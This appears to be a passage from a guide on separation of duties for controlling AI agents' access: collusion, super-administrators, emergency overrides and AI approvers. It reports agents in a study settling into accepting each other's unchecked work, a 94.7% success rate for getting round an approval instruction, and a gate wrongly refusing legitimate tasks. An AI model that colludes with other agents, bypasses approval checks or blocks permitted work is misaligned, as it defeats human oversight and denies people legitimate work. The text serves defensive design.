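Separation of duties is weakest when two people collude. NIST claims only that AC-5, its separation-of-duties control, reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A maker and an approver who agree to keep an agent's access can produce an ordinary record of a request and an approval.

Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder to arrange. If a requester has one accomplice among ten approvers, a request has a 10% chance of reaching that person. But if the requester can withdraw and resubmit the request, five attempts raise the chance to 41%. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the original approver. The auditor should come from outside the team and look for pairs of people who approve each other's requests unusually often.

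A junior engineer who has to approve their manager's requests may feel too pressured to refuse, even if the two have no secret agreement. The approver should therefore not report to the requester, and should be able to pass a doubtful request to someone else without giving a reason.

### Small teams

A small company may not have three people to run an agent, but two can still avoid the worst combinations of duties. One requests access and changes the configuration, and the other gives approvals, controls the logs and does the audits. Neither can then both start an extension of the agent's access and hide it. This split still goes against NIST's advice to separate access administration from audit, and nobody checks the second person's approvals. The company can compensate by having an outsider, such as its accountant or IT supplier, check a sample of those approvals every few months.

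If only one person understands the agent, a second person's approval may be a formality. A manager who can't read the settings can still answer simpler questions, such as whether a migration is finished and who needs the results. A company with one employee can't divide these roles, but it can choose a platform that limits how long every grant of access lasts, keep a copy of the logs with an outside provider, and avoid giving the agent access that one person could use to do serious harm.

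### Platform super-administrators

A super-administrator can usually change any setting on a platform, including the list of approvers. That person may hold none of the forbidden combinations today but could acquire any of them in a minute. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this problem with O'Hara. Removing the role is rarely practical, because somebody has to repair the platform when everything else fails.

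One solution is the two-key principle. The administrator does everyday work through an account with fewer privileges, and logging in to the super-administrator account takes two people, each holding part of the credentials. The organisation should also check that no everyday account can create another super-administrator, since that would let one person bypass the two-person login.

Where an organisation can't prevent misuse, it has to rely on detecting it afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but can't avoid damaging the cabinet. They note that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record. A super-administrator's actions therefore need to be sent, as they happen, to a log outside the administrator's control. A nightly copy would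 leave the administrator several hours to edit the log before it was copied.

### Emergency access

The only engineer on call at night may need access that normally requires a second person. NIST's catalogue provides for this with an "audited override", which lets someone bypass the usual access controls in cases such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. The organisation decides in advance who may use it and under what conditions.

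The override temporarily lets one person both approve and change the configuration, a combination that is normally barred. It must not let that person control the logs or extend the override. The system should alert the auditor as soon as someone uses the override. As with other emergency changes, the access should expire automatically, and someone who did not work on the incident should review it afterwards.

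An insider could also cause or invent an emergency. If only the person who declares it can access the evidence, the later review has to rely on that person's account. The auditor needs independent evidence that something was wrong, such as customer complaints or alerts from a system that person doesn't run.

### AI agents as approvers

The six agencies suggest that several agents can jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, while high-stakes actions also need a human's approval. This saves people's time, but several agents may add much less assurance than people would expect from their number.

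*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI system shared errors when grading work. These studies do not measure how often two agents would both approve a bad change, but they suggest that the 9% calculated by assuming independence is optimistic for two AI reviewers, even from different suppliers.

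Agents that check each other repeatedly may also stop checking. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that must reject each other's work unless they have read its complete log. The log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must reject everything. Over several rounds, the agents can settle into accepting the work anyway, even though nobody told them to cheat.

A written instruction to ask for approval is weak protection too. Jing gave three models such an instruction, and 94.7% of attempts to get round it succeeded. Jing counted a request for confirmation as a success for the attacker, assuming that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. The figure therefore understates how well the models did if a person was there to answer, but many organisations want AI approvers so that no person has to answer.

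An AI reviewer is safer if it can refuse a change or send it to a person, but can't grant access by itself. If it makes a mistake, it then either causes a delay or misses a problem that a human might still catch. Someone other than the maker has to configure the reviewer, for the same reason that the maker should not choose a friendly human approver.

### Delay, refusals and unapproved agents

If a team makes 200 changes a month and a second review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a month. Waiting for the reviewer usually takes longer than the review, especially when the two people work in different time zones. Technical controls can also block legitimate work. Jing's full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of where the agent could work. The separate gate itself caused none of these refusals, so poor coordination,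 rather than separation, accounts for much of the disruption.

Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their design principles because a protection works only if people use it routinely. Slow approval can lead staff to use unapproved agents, which nobody reviews.

In the earlier example, one reviewer lets through 30% of bad changes and two independent reviewers let through 9%. But if the extra delay pushes 23% of the bad changes onto unapproved agents, where nobody reviews them, the total returns to 30%. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, a shift of only 13% cancels the benefit. An insider who plans to misuse an agent is more likely than most people to take the unapproved route, and honest colleagues who already use it make that choice look normal.

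It therefore makes sense to require a second person's approval only for changes that could extend access or hide its use. These include later end dates, wider permissions, and changes to approval rules, logging or the list of approvers. If 30 of the 200 monthly changes are of this kind, reviews take five hours a month instead of 33. Changes that only reduce the agent's access can go ahead without a second approval.
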